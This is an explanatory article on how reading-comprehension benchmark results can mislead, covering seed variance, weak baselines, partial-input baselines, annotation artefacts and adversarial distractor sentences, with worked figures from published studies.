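Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about passages, the average accuracy was 85.1% and the standard deviation was 0.24 points. On MultiRC, where a question about a passage can have several correct answers, the average was 79.0% and the standard deviation was 12.2 points. One failed run could explain the larger deviation, since four runs at 85.1% and one at 54.6% would give the same average and standard deviation.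 A developer who used that failed run as the baseline could report a gain of about 30 points from changing only the seed.

Even without such failures, random variation between training runs can matter more than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark. Repeated runs of the same recipe work as a control because they show how large a difference can arise when only the seed changes.

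Fixing the random seed does not eliminate variation between runs. *AQLoRA* (2026) examines a form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the pretrained weights fixed. Three runs with the same seed varied as much as six with different seeds, because the training software was not fully deterministic. Results from a small number of runs can also mislead. After three runs per method, AQLoRA looked much less reproducible than its competitor (p = 0.03), but after a fourth run of each, there was little evidence of a difference (p = 0.60).

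If developers run a model many times and report only the best result, some of the apparent gain is luck. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-Large 625 times on each of three small datasets, changing only the random seeds. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, their best run scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier publications. On a paraphrase task, BERT's best run even beat the published scores of XLNet and RoBERTa. These datasets are not reading-comprehension benchmarks, but developers fine-tune BERT for reading comprehension in much the same way.

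Some of the best runs were probably better models, since other runs had failed to learn the task. But part of the 7-point improvement on RTE is likely to be luck. Dodge and colleagues chose the best run on the same 277 validation questions they used to measure the improvement, and with so few questions, each score had a standard error of about 2.5 points.

If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points above the mean. A developer who compares the best of ten runs with a single run of an equally good baseline will therefore see an average gain of about 3 points. Comparing medians over the same number of runs avoids this bias, and one failed run has little effect on a median. Liu and colleagues reported medians over five random seeds when they compared ways of training BERT.

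### Tuning budgets and weak baselines

Averaging over many runs does not help a baseline if its settings are bad in every run. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, is especially important. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants that earlier papers had presented as improvements, tuning the learning rate for each. The best scores mostly differed by no more than 1 to 2 points.

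Using the same learning rate for every method looks fair but isn't. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma-3-1B for mathematics with plain LoRA and with a variant called PiSSA:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Best for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% |

A developer could report a lead of more than 4 points for either method just by choosing the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found a similar effect on GSM8K, where one variant led plain LoRA by 11 points at a very low learning rate. Such gains frequently disappeared after a wider search. Lee and colleagues tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters and did not test all variants, so some variants may have a real advantage. They mention one that scored about 2 points higher than plain LoRA in another team's thorough search.

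Alhazmi and Jiang's comparison on the first part of ReCAM seems to have used a weak baseline. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 64.5%, 21 points below ELECTRA-large (85.9%). Xie, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *IIE-NLP-Eyas at SemEval-2021 Task 4*, had already fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the same task and reached 82.1% on the development questions. Alhazmi and Jiang made one pass through the training data with a learning rate of 0.0001, while Xie and colleagues made three to ten passes and tried learning rates five to ten times lower. These settings probably explain much of the 18-point difference between the two RoBERTa-large results.

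ELECTRA's lead shrank from 21 points to 4 with the better-tuned baseline. When Xie and colleagues also put markers around each candidate word, RoBERTa reached 87.7% and overtook the basic ELECTRA model. The poor RoBERTa score is therefore weak evidence about which model better understands abstract words.

Weak baselines also distorted comparisons before pretrained models. On the CNN part of the CNN/Daily Mail benchmark, the two original non-neural baselines scored 40.2% and 50.9%, and the best of the original neural readers scored 63.8%, a lead of about 13 points. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, suspected that the baselines were too weak. They built a conventional classifier that considered, for example, how often each name occurred in the article and whether the words beside it matched those beside the blank in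 the question. It scored 67.9%, about 4 points higher than the best of the original neural readers.

Chen and colleagues also improved one of the original neural readers, and their version averaged 72.7% over five seeds, about 5 points above the strong classifier. That lead is less impressive than one of 13 points, but it is much better evidence that the neural approach added something.

### Simple baselines built automatically

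Baselines can be weak because researchers have little incentive to spend weeks improving a competitor to their own method. AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (October 2026), Ellington, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers that presented new deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each attempt, Claude wrote one script that could run for up to 30 minutes without a graphics processor or pretrained weights.

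Ellington and colleagues measured the strength of a baseline by how much of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor it recovered:

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published method − trivial)

A trivial predictor might always choose the most common answer. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published method. Of 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

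The result is strong evidence that good baselines can often be built with few resources, but it may understate how much the published methods contributed. Claude could often see the published score in the task documentation and may have seen the papers or data during training. Ellington and colleagues also used the published scores instead of rerunning the deep-learning methods under the same limits. "Simple" is a loose description too, because 47 of the 157 successful scripts used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.

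The formula also applies to reading benchmarks, although none of the 36 tasks was a reading test. On ReCAM, where guessing scores 20%, Alhazmi and Jiang's RoBERTa baseline had a strength of (64.5 − 20) / (85.9 − 20), or 68%, relative to ELECTRA. Xie and colleagues' version of the same model had a strength of 94%.

An automatic check for reading benchmarks would need two kinds of baseline. The first is a script without pretrained weights, which has little chance of learning English in 30 minutes, so if it scored well, many of the questions probably require little reading. The second is a set of smaller models that the AI system fine-tunes itself, with a proper learning-rate search and several seeds for each, to find out whether the comparison with them was fair.

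## Answering without the passage

Researchers can test whether a benchmark requires reading by removing the passages and counting how many questions a model still gets right. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the questions and options from RACE without the passages. The models answered between 47% and 67% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

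Some correct answers given without the passage probably come from annotation artefacts and some from general knowledge. General knowledge is more likely to help outside the benchmark, so a high score without the passage needs further tests to tell the two apart.

### How writers leave artefacts

Many artefacts arise when writers try to save effort. In natural language inference, a task related to reading comprehension, a model gets two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs. An easy way to contradict "A man is sitting in a restaurant" is to write that nobody is sitting there, so words like "nobody" came to signal a contradiction. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained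 a RoBERTa-base model on the second sentences alone. It labelled 70% of the test pairs correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

Artefacts can also arise when right and wrong options come from different sources. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending to a short description. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that LLaMA-2 70B chose the right ending 58.5% of the time when it saw only the four endings and not the description. They suspect that differences in style helped it.

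Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that checking questions one at a time does not reveal such patterns. No single use of "nobody" is suspicious, and the pattern appears only when someone counts thousands of uses.

Even a mild bias is enough. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model it as selective discarding. Take a test with two options per question, and suppose that a certain word would occur equally often in right and wrong options if writers had no bias. A writer who drafts an option with this word always keeps it if it is right. If it is wrong, the writer discards it with probability r and starts again. Out of 100 drafts with the word, 50 right options and 50 × (1 − r) wrong ones survive, so the share of right options among the survivors is

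P(right | word) = 50 / (50 + 50 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If writers discard one wrong draft in ten, the share is 1/1.9, or 52.6%. Collecting more questions from the same writers does not bring it back to 50%. It only makes the bias easier to detect. The usual test statistic is

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of options that contain the word. A share of 52.6% gives a z of 0.5 with 100 options, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 5.3 with 10,000.

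Gardner and colleagues applied a version of this test to the 28,000 distinct words in SNLI. Even with a very strict threshold, they found that many words, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to", were detectably linked to one label. A fine-tuned model had learned these links. When its whole input was a single word, it gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for strongly linked words than for weakly linked ones.

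### How to build a partial-input baseline

Researchers look for artefacts with a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each question. Feng and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test question down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training questions.
4. Test it on the reduced test questions.

A model trained with passages may fail without them just because the input looks unfamiliar, even if the options contain many clues. Step 3 therefore retrains the model without passages, so that it can learn only from the rest of the input.

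Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, replaced the withheld part of each example with random material, which let them keep each network's design unchanged. For a question-only model, they turned the passage into gibberish with the candidate answers at random positions. For a passage-only model, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. Balepur and colleagues used prompted models, so they skipped the training and put a few solved examples in the prompt, with the same parts removed as in the test questions.

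For multiple-choice tests, the choice of what to remove determines which explanations the baseline can test:

| Input | What the model can still use |
|---|---|
| Question and options | General knowledge, remembered test items, cues in the wording |
| Passage and options | Features of likely answers, such as the name that occurs most often in the passage |
| Options only | Cues in the options, and guesses about what the question was |

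The tester then compares the result with chance and with the model's score on the full input. A result well above chance means that some questions can be answered without the missing part. If the result is also close to the score on the full input, the missing part contributed little to that model's performance.

### Early benchmarks without their passages

Kaushik and Lipton built such baselines for five benchmarks, including the Children's Book Test. Each example in that test gives a model 20 sentences from a story and, as the "question," the 21st sentence with a word missing. The model chooses the missing word from ten candidates.

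| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, named entities | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD | 79.1 F1 | 4.0 F1 | 14.8 F1 |

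The question-only models scored 3.2 points higher than the models with the full input on verbs and 1.7 points higher on prepositions. This isn't very surprising, since a reader can complete "She put the cup ___ the table" without knowing anything about the story. The differences are small, and Kaushik and Lipton don't report how much scores vary between runs, so including the stories may not have lowered the scores. But it didn't measurably raise them either, at least for this fairly weak network.

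For named entities, a stronger network did benefit from the story, but its question-only version still scored 50.6%, higher than 16 of the 19 results published by the benchmark's creators. A developer could have reported a gain over most of the published systems with a model that did not use the story's 20 sentences.

On SQuAD, by contrast, the network's F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question. Kaushik and Lipton conclude that SQuAD is unusually well designed, but part of the drop comes from its format. A multiple-choice model always has a short list to choose from, while a span model without a real passage has to find a few words in gibberish. The low scores show that models need both the passage and the question to do well on SQuAD, but not that they use the two together as a careful reader would.

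Writers can largely avoid these artefacts in multiple-choice questions too. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected 4,340 four-option questions from crowdworkers who had first passed a reading test and a writing test. Graders of the writing test checked whether the wrong options would tempt someone who had not read the passage carefully. The instructions for the main task also gave questions answerable without the passage as bad examples. Sugawara and colleagues found no severe artefacts, and a strong model's scores fell sharply when they removed the passage, the question or both.

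### An argument test that BERT passed without the arguments

Niven and Kao studied an extreme case in a related task, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item contains a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

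In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), BERT-Large reached 77.0% in the best of 20 fine-tuning runs, compared with 79.8% for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT could have learned the necessary facts about search engines and monopolies from only 1,210 training items, so they looked for cues in the warrants.

They use three quantities to describe a cue k, such as the word "not". Its applicability α_k is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is right:

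π_k = (applicable items where the warrant with k is right) / α_k

Its coverage is the share of all n items to which the cue applies:

ξ_k = α_k / n

For "not", productivity is 0.61 and coverage is 0.64 over the whole dataset. In 100 typical items, 64 would have "not" in exactly one warrant, and that warrant would be right in about 39 of them. A model that picked the warrant with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would score

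0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

This is better than chance but far below 77%. On the test items alone, where productivity is 0.52 and coverage is 0.77, the same rule would score only about 51.5%, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. Niven and Kao found other cues, mostly common words like "is" and "are", and retrained BERT on parts of the input to measure the cues' combined effect.

| Input | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
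|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

BERT's best run with the warrants alone scored 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to 71 to get 77, and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance.

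Adding up the gains is weak evidence for this. It compares the luckiest runs from four sets of 20, and gains from different inputs don't necessarily add up. The same method applied to the medians predicts about 40% for the full input, because adding the reason lowers the median by 10 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17. The actual median was 71.2%. The low medians probably reflect runs in which BERT failed to learn, a common problem with small training sets. Even if the sum were reliable, some of the four points gained from the reason could come from a real connection between the reason and the right warrant.

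Niven and Kao's other experiment is much stronger. The dataset's creators had written each wrong warrant so that, together with the reason, it supports the opposite of the claim. Niven and Kao could therefore copy every item, negate the claim and swap which warrant is right. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Across the originals and copies, every warrant is right once and wrong once. A model that ignores the claim gives the same answer to an item and its copy, so it gets exactly one of them right and scores 50%.

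BERT, still trained on the original items, scored 53.3% on this set in its best run and 50.5% in its median run. The full mirrored set is half original items and half copies, so a model that scores 71% on the originals and 50% overall must score about 29% on the copies. We would expect this score if the model kept choosing the same warrants after the claim had changed.

The mirrored set shows that BERT's score of 77% was not evidence of comprehension. Niven and Kao go further and infer that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The mirrored set doesn't quite show that, because a model with a slight grasp of the arguments would also score about 50% if it usually followed the cues instead.

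Later results on the mirrored set are sparse. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models could choose between the warrants without fine-tuning. The researchers joined the reason, a warrant and the claim into one sentence, and took the version to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. RoBERTa-large scored 59.9%, BERT-large 51.7% and humans 90.9%. RoBERTa had not trained on this dataset's cues, so its score, ten points above chance, is better evidence of some relevant ability than BERT's 77% was, though it is far below the human score.

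These models are now seven years old. Niven and Kao wanted the mirrored set to become the standard, but not everyone has adopted it. *ArgBench* (2026), by Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, collects 46 argumentation tasks to evaluate recent models and lists the original data as the source of its warrant-identification task. A high score on that task could still be partly due to the old cues.

### Answers that a model already knows

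The cues BERT used in the warrants were specific to one dataset. A large model that answers without the passage may instead be using knowledge that would help it elsewhere. Without reading the invented Lenby passage, someone who knows that ice keeps boats in port may guess why the ferry company moved its boats. A reading test should not count that answer as evidence of reading, but the answer doesn't necessarily mean that the question writer left a clue.

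*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses fresh news to limit such knowledge. Its software collects articles from the past 24 hours and has GPT-4.1 write four-option questions about them. On 22 March 2025 it produced 2,350 questions, and Li and colleagues tested a range of models on them with and without the article.

| Model | Without article | With article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 31.1% | 59.1% |
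| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 57.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% |

Without the article, the small models scored close to chance and the larger ones scored far above it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to background knowledge, because today's news often continues a story that has run for months.

Some questions were not about news at all. One asked when the boxer George Foreman was born, with 1949, 1974, 2009 and 2011 as the possible years. When people checked 200 questions from a different day, only 66% were both clear and answerable only from that day's news. If a model knew the answers to the other 34% and guessed on the rest, it would score

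0.34 + 0.66 × 0.25 ≈ 0.505

GPT-4o scored almost ten points more than that. If the March questions were of similar quality, old facts and guessing cannot explain its whole score. Knowledge of ongoing stories could account for the rest, but so could cues in the options, which a language model also wrote. Li and colleagues didn't test models on the options alone, which would have helped separate these two explanations.

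The scores on RACE raise the same problem, and its passages are also much older, so contamination is possible. Eltahir and colleagues tested whether three models could answer questions without the passage. At least two of the three chose the right answer for 64.4% of the RACE questions. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts, the figure was 49.7%. Independent guessing by all three models would have given 15.6%.

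They removed those questions from QuALITY and tested Qwen3-8B, a model they had not used for the filtering, on the rest. It scored 33% without the passage, still above chance but much closer to it. They could not filter RACE the same way because too few questions per passage would have remained.

### Pooling the options

Even with the passage in front of it, a model can find the right option by ruling out the others. Eltahir and colleagues made this harder by pooling answers. They take several questions about one passage, put all their options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. It may use each option only once. For N questions and M options in total, the chance of guessing every answer is

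(M − N)! / M!

If five four-option questions share one pool of 20 options, and the model guesses a different option for each question, its chance of getting all five right is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million. If it guesses on each question separately, the chance is one in 1,024.

They call the drop from ordinary to pooled accuracy the "elimination credit", and on QuALITY it was largest for weak models. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b each lost 24. The two Gemini and Qwen models were also much closer under ordinary multiple choice on RACE:

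| Model | RACE, ordinary | RACE, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 63.7% |
| Difference | 6.8 points | 29.2 points |

So the multiple-choice format can hide or inflate a stronger model's advantage. The longer prompt does not seem to have caused the drop. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages, the list was just as long, but every model did at least as well on QuALITY as it had with ordinary multiple choice.

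Calling the lost points "credit" implies that they were undeserved, but some are earned by reading, as when a reader checks four options against the passage and rejects three. Pooling also doesn't make the test depend more on the passage. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the RACE passages, models lost on average 43% of their accuracy under ordinary multiple choice and 37% in the pooled version.

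### How much of a score needs more than the options

A partial-input score puts limits on how much of a full score could come from the cues left in the partial input. In the earlier invented example, the small model scored 66% after fine-tuning and the large one 86%. Suppose the developers retrain both on the answer options alone, and the small model scores 40% and the large one 55%.

Let F be the share of questions that a model gets right with the full input, and O the share it gets right from the options. The share it gets right both times cannot be larger than O. So the share it gets right only with the full input is at least F − O:

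Small model: 66 − 40 = 26 points

Large model: 86 − 55 = 31 points

The true shares may be larger, because a model may get different questions right in the two tests. Neither share can exceed the percentage of questions that the model gets wrong from the options alone, so the share is between 26% and 60% for the small model and between 31% and 45% for the large one. These ranges overlap, so the scores don't establish that the large model makes better use of the rest of the input. The developers could count the exact shares from each model's answers to the individual questions.

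The large model's 15-point lead on the options alone does not show that 15 points of its 20-point lead come from cues, because the model may work out from the passage an answer that it could also have guessed from the options. The bound also concerns everything beyond the options, including the question. To find out how much depends on the passage, the developers need a baseline that keeps the question but omits the passage.

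On RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% with the passage and 67.4% without it, while Qwen3-8B scored 86.6% and 47.1%. The passage therefore made a difference on at least 28.9% of the questions for Gemini and 39.5% for Qwen. Gemini led by about 10 points with the passage and 20 without it. Its lead on RACE is poor evidence that it reads better than Qwen, because the lead was larger when neither model could see the passage. The smaller lead with the passage does not show that Qwen reads better either, since Gemini's score was near the maximum and had little room to rise.

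### What partial-input scores can miss

A benchmark can contain artefacts even if models score poorly on partial input. Feng and colleagues showed this by encoding the answers in SNLI with one code word added to each of the two sentences in an item. A with B meant that the second sentence followed from the first, A with F meant a contradiction, and A with D meant neither. B, D and F each had a different meaning when paired with other code words. Because no single code word revealed the answer, a model needed both sentences to use the code, but with both it could get every item right without understanding either sentence.

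The real SNLI contains milder versions of this problem. A BERT model given only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the first sentence, the model scored 74.6% and solved 15% of the items the earlier version got wrong. For example, it correctly judged that "The young boy is crying" contradicted a first sentence whose last noun was "camera". In similar training examples, children near a camera were often smiling. Feng and colleagues call this pattern an artefact, but people do tend to smile at cameras, so it could also count as weak general knowledge.

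A high partial-input score shows that a model could do well without the missing part, but a model that has the full input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this with a person who learns a task from examples that happen to contain giveaways. The person would use the giveaways if they had nothing else, but might learn to do the task properly if they had the full examples.

To find out what models actually do, Srikanth and Rudinger chose items that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly. They edited only the context, so that the correct label changed. For example, they moved a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, so that "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" became true. They did this for 300 items from SNLI and 300 from a related task that asks whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely.

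A RoBERTa-base model trained on the unedited data gave the new label in 75 to 76% of cases on the related task. On SNLI it averaged about 73%, but its score varied widely with the type of edit. It scored 90% when the edit changed a contradiction to an entailment, and only 42% when the edit changed a neutral sentence to an entailment. A word-counting model with access to the full text scored 16% on the SNLI items, so the edits had not introduced simple new cues.

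RoBERTa scored 70% from partial input on SNLI, close to BERT's 71% from the warrants alone. After the edits, RoBERTa's predictions mostly followed the new context, while BERT's score fell to chance. One likely reason is that SNLI has hundreds of times as many training examples as the argument task. SNLI's sentences are also simpler. The partial-input scores alone would not have shown this difference between the models. Srikanth and Rudinger recommend treating a high partial-input score as a warning that a model might be ignoring context, and testing separately whether it does.

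Balepur and colleagues question whether a correct answer from partial input always comes from a superficial cue. They gave four models only the answer options from HellaSwag and two tests of knowledge, ARC and MMLU. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter, and larger models tended to do better.

They then tested whether the models had memorised the answers by giving them the question with four identical or blank options, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. None did much better than chance. They also asked models to judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they seem to have compared the options with one another.

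A model might also work out the missing question. If the options are four planets, the question is probably about planets, and if three are gas giants, it may ask for a rocky one. Balepur and colleagues had the models write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as answering directly from the options. They examined 50 ARC questions that LLaMA-2 had answered correctly this way. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the question LLaMA-2 had written, and 42% of those written questions had the same meaning as the original.

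Reconstructing a question from its answer options takes some skill, so high options-only scores reflect more than crude tricks. On ARC, which is meant to measure science knowledge, a model that recovers the question still needs that knowledge to answer it. That skill does little to defend high options-only scores on a reading benchmark, though, because the model has still answered without the passage.

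### Which correlations count as artefacts?

Researchers also disagree about which cues a language test should exclude. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word in a test of language understanding should make any label more likely. Even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious by this standard, because a competent reader knows that a review may say "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically. They accept that a company that only wants to sort reviews has good reason to use the link, but it becomes a problem when the score is used as evidence that a model understands how people express opinions.

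Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this standard groups very different correlations together. Suppose that in a collection of reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive opinions. Changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" keeps the opinion positive, but changing it to "The pizza was greasy" does not. The correlation with "pizza" exists only because these reviewers like pizza, and a model that relies on it will fail with reviewers who don't. The correlation with "amazing" is much more likely to hold elsewhere.

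Eisenstein also uses a simple model of such sentences to find the conditions under which no word would carry information about the label. Reviewers would have to praise pizza as often as they criticise it, and use a negation in half of the positive reviews ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). Hardly any real collection of text meets these conditions, so nearly every word will correlate with some label. Test designers therefore have to use their knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful.

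Eisenstein's substitution test clearly identifies some cues in reading benchmarks as artefacts. Padding a wrong option with harmless words makes it longer without making it right, so a link between length and correctness is an artefact. The word "not" in Niven and Kao's warrants is harder to classify. Adding "not" to a warrant usually changes whether it is right, so the test does not mark the word as an artefact, even though BERT's reliance on it was plainly a fault. Eisenstein acknowledges a similar difficulty, which is that neither his criterion nor the stricter one separates negations from the adjectives they modify.

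The mirrored set avoids this question by making every warrant right once and wrong once. But balancing single cues still leaves combinations of cues in the data. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations, and that balancing is unlikely to remove them all. Niven and Kao saw this when they also trained models on items with negated claims and the models scored above chance again. They attributed the result to patterns across the words of the claim and the warrant together.

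## Shortcuts that use the passage

A model that fails without the passage must be using it, but a shortcut may let the model answer from only a few of the passage's words. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD. The question asks what a geologist should find to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. A sentence in the passage begins "Finding the key bed" and then repeats most of the question. A program can match the two and copy the words that fill the gap, which requires no knowledge of faults or beds.

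An even cruder shortcut uses only the question word and the passage. If a question begins with "when" and the passage contains a single date, that date is probably the answer. Questions meant to require two steps often allow shortcuts too, because the passages may make the second step easy to guess without the first.

### A word-matching program at work

Suppose the question about the Lenby passage is "To which dock did the ferry firm shift its boats?" A simple program could answer it in three steps:

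1. Keep the question's content words, which are dock, ferry, firm, shift and boats.
2. Count how many of them occur in each sentence. The first sentence contains three (ferry, boats and dock) and the second contains one (dock).
3. Go to the sentence with the highest count and return the phrase that describes a dock.

The program correctly returns "the southern dock". If we add the sentence "The fishing firm shifted its boats to the western dock" to the end of the passage, a careful reader still gives the same answer, because the question is about the ferry firm. But the new sentence contains four of the five content words, so the program now returns "the western dock".

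An edit tests for a shortcut only if the shortcut and the intended reading lead to different answers. If we changed "southern" to "northern" in the original passage, the program would return "the northern dock", which would again be correct, so this edit would not reveal the shortcut.

### Distractor sentences

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) adds misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. To produce them, software changes the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then combines the changed question with a fake answer of the right type to make a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any statements that answer the original question. For a question about the city Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence could be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

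In the main test, each model got up to five versions of a passage with different added sentences, and only its worst answer counted. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop came from counting the worst of several attempts, which picks up ordinary slips. A second test added one randomly chosen sentence, the same for every model:

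| Reader | Original passage | One sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 F1 | 30.4 F1 |
| BiDAF, single model | 75.5 F1 | 45.7 F1 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single model | 78.5 F1 | 56.0 F1 |
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 F1 | 49.8 F1 |
| Humans | 92.6 F1 | 89.2 F1 |

The ReasoNet ensemble led logistic regression by 30.7 points on the original passages and by 19.4 points after the edit, so it kept much of its gain over the simple baseline. It led Mnemonic Reader by 2.6 points on the original passages but trailed it by 6.2 points after the edit.

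When an added sentence turned a model's right answer into a wrong one in the main test, the model took the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for humans. Some of the models' correct answers also look like word matching. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

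Jia and Liang also searched for strings of ten words, usually gibberish, that would mislead a particular model. These cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7, but a string made for one model usually lowered the scores of others much less. Strings made for the BiDAF ensemble reduced its F1 to 2.7 but left an ensemble of a different design at 51.1. The very low scores are therefore better evidence of weaknesses in individual networks than of a shortcut that they all share.

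### Removing words and word order

Researchers can also remove information and see which questions a model still answers correctly. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) ran 12 such tests on ten datasets in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on the normal training questions and tested it on altered ones. If BERT still answered a question correctly, that question did not require the removed information.

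| What BERT received | SQuAD 1.1 | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 91.5 F1 | 68.8% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 F1 | 66.8% |
| Content words only | 80.7 F1 | 62.0% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 F1 | 59.7% |
| All words of the passage shuffled | 35.9 F1 | 51.7% |
| Function words only | 17.4 F1 | 43.2% |
| Codes in place of words | 61.2 F1 | 26.1% |

Function words are words like "the", "of" and "not". For the last row, Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in the passage and question with a code made up of its part of speech and a number, then retrained BERT. Each word kept the same code throughout, so BERT could tell when a word from the question appeared in the passage, but not what the word meant. BERT still got about two thirds of its normal score on SQuAD. On RACE it scored close to chance, probably because the answer options there often use different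 words from the passage.

Shuffling all the words in RACE's passages lowered BERT's score by 17 points. But BERT scored 43.2% with function words alone, which leave almost nothing of the passage, so adding the content words in random order raised its score by only about 8 points. The shuffling on SQuAD was less thorough. To keep each answer intact, the researchers shuffled chunks of text as long as the answer, so long chunks preserved some word order.

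Part of the drop on SQuAD came from unfamiliar input. When BERT was also trained on text with the words shuffled within each sentence, its F1 rose from 62.1 to 82.4. These scores show that a model can answer many SQuAD questions without using word order, but not that BERT ignores word order when it is available.

The researchers also examined 20 questions per dataset that BERT had answered correctly in their original form. With only content words left, people could find a basis for the answer in all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the 20 RACE questions, so these questions were simply easy. When RACE's passages were fully shuffled, people could find one for only 30% of the questions, while BERT answered 75% correctly. BERT was probably using patterns in the options and passages that people don't notice.

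### Two-step questions answered in one step

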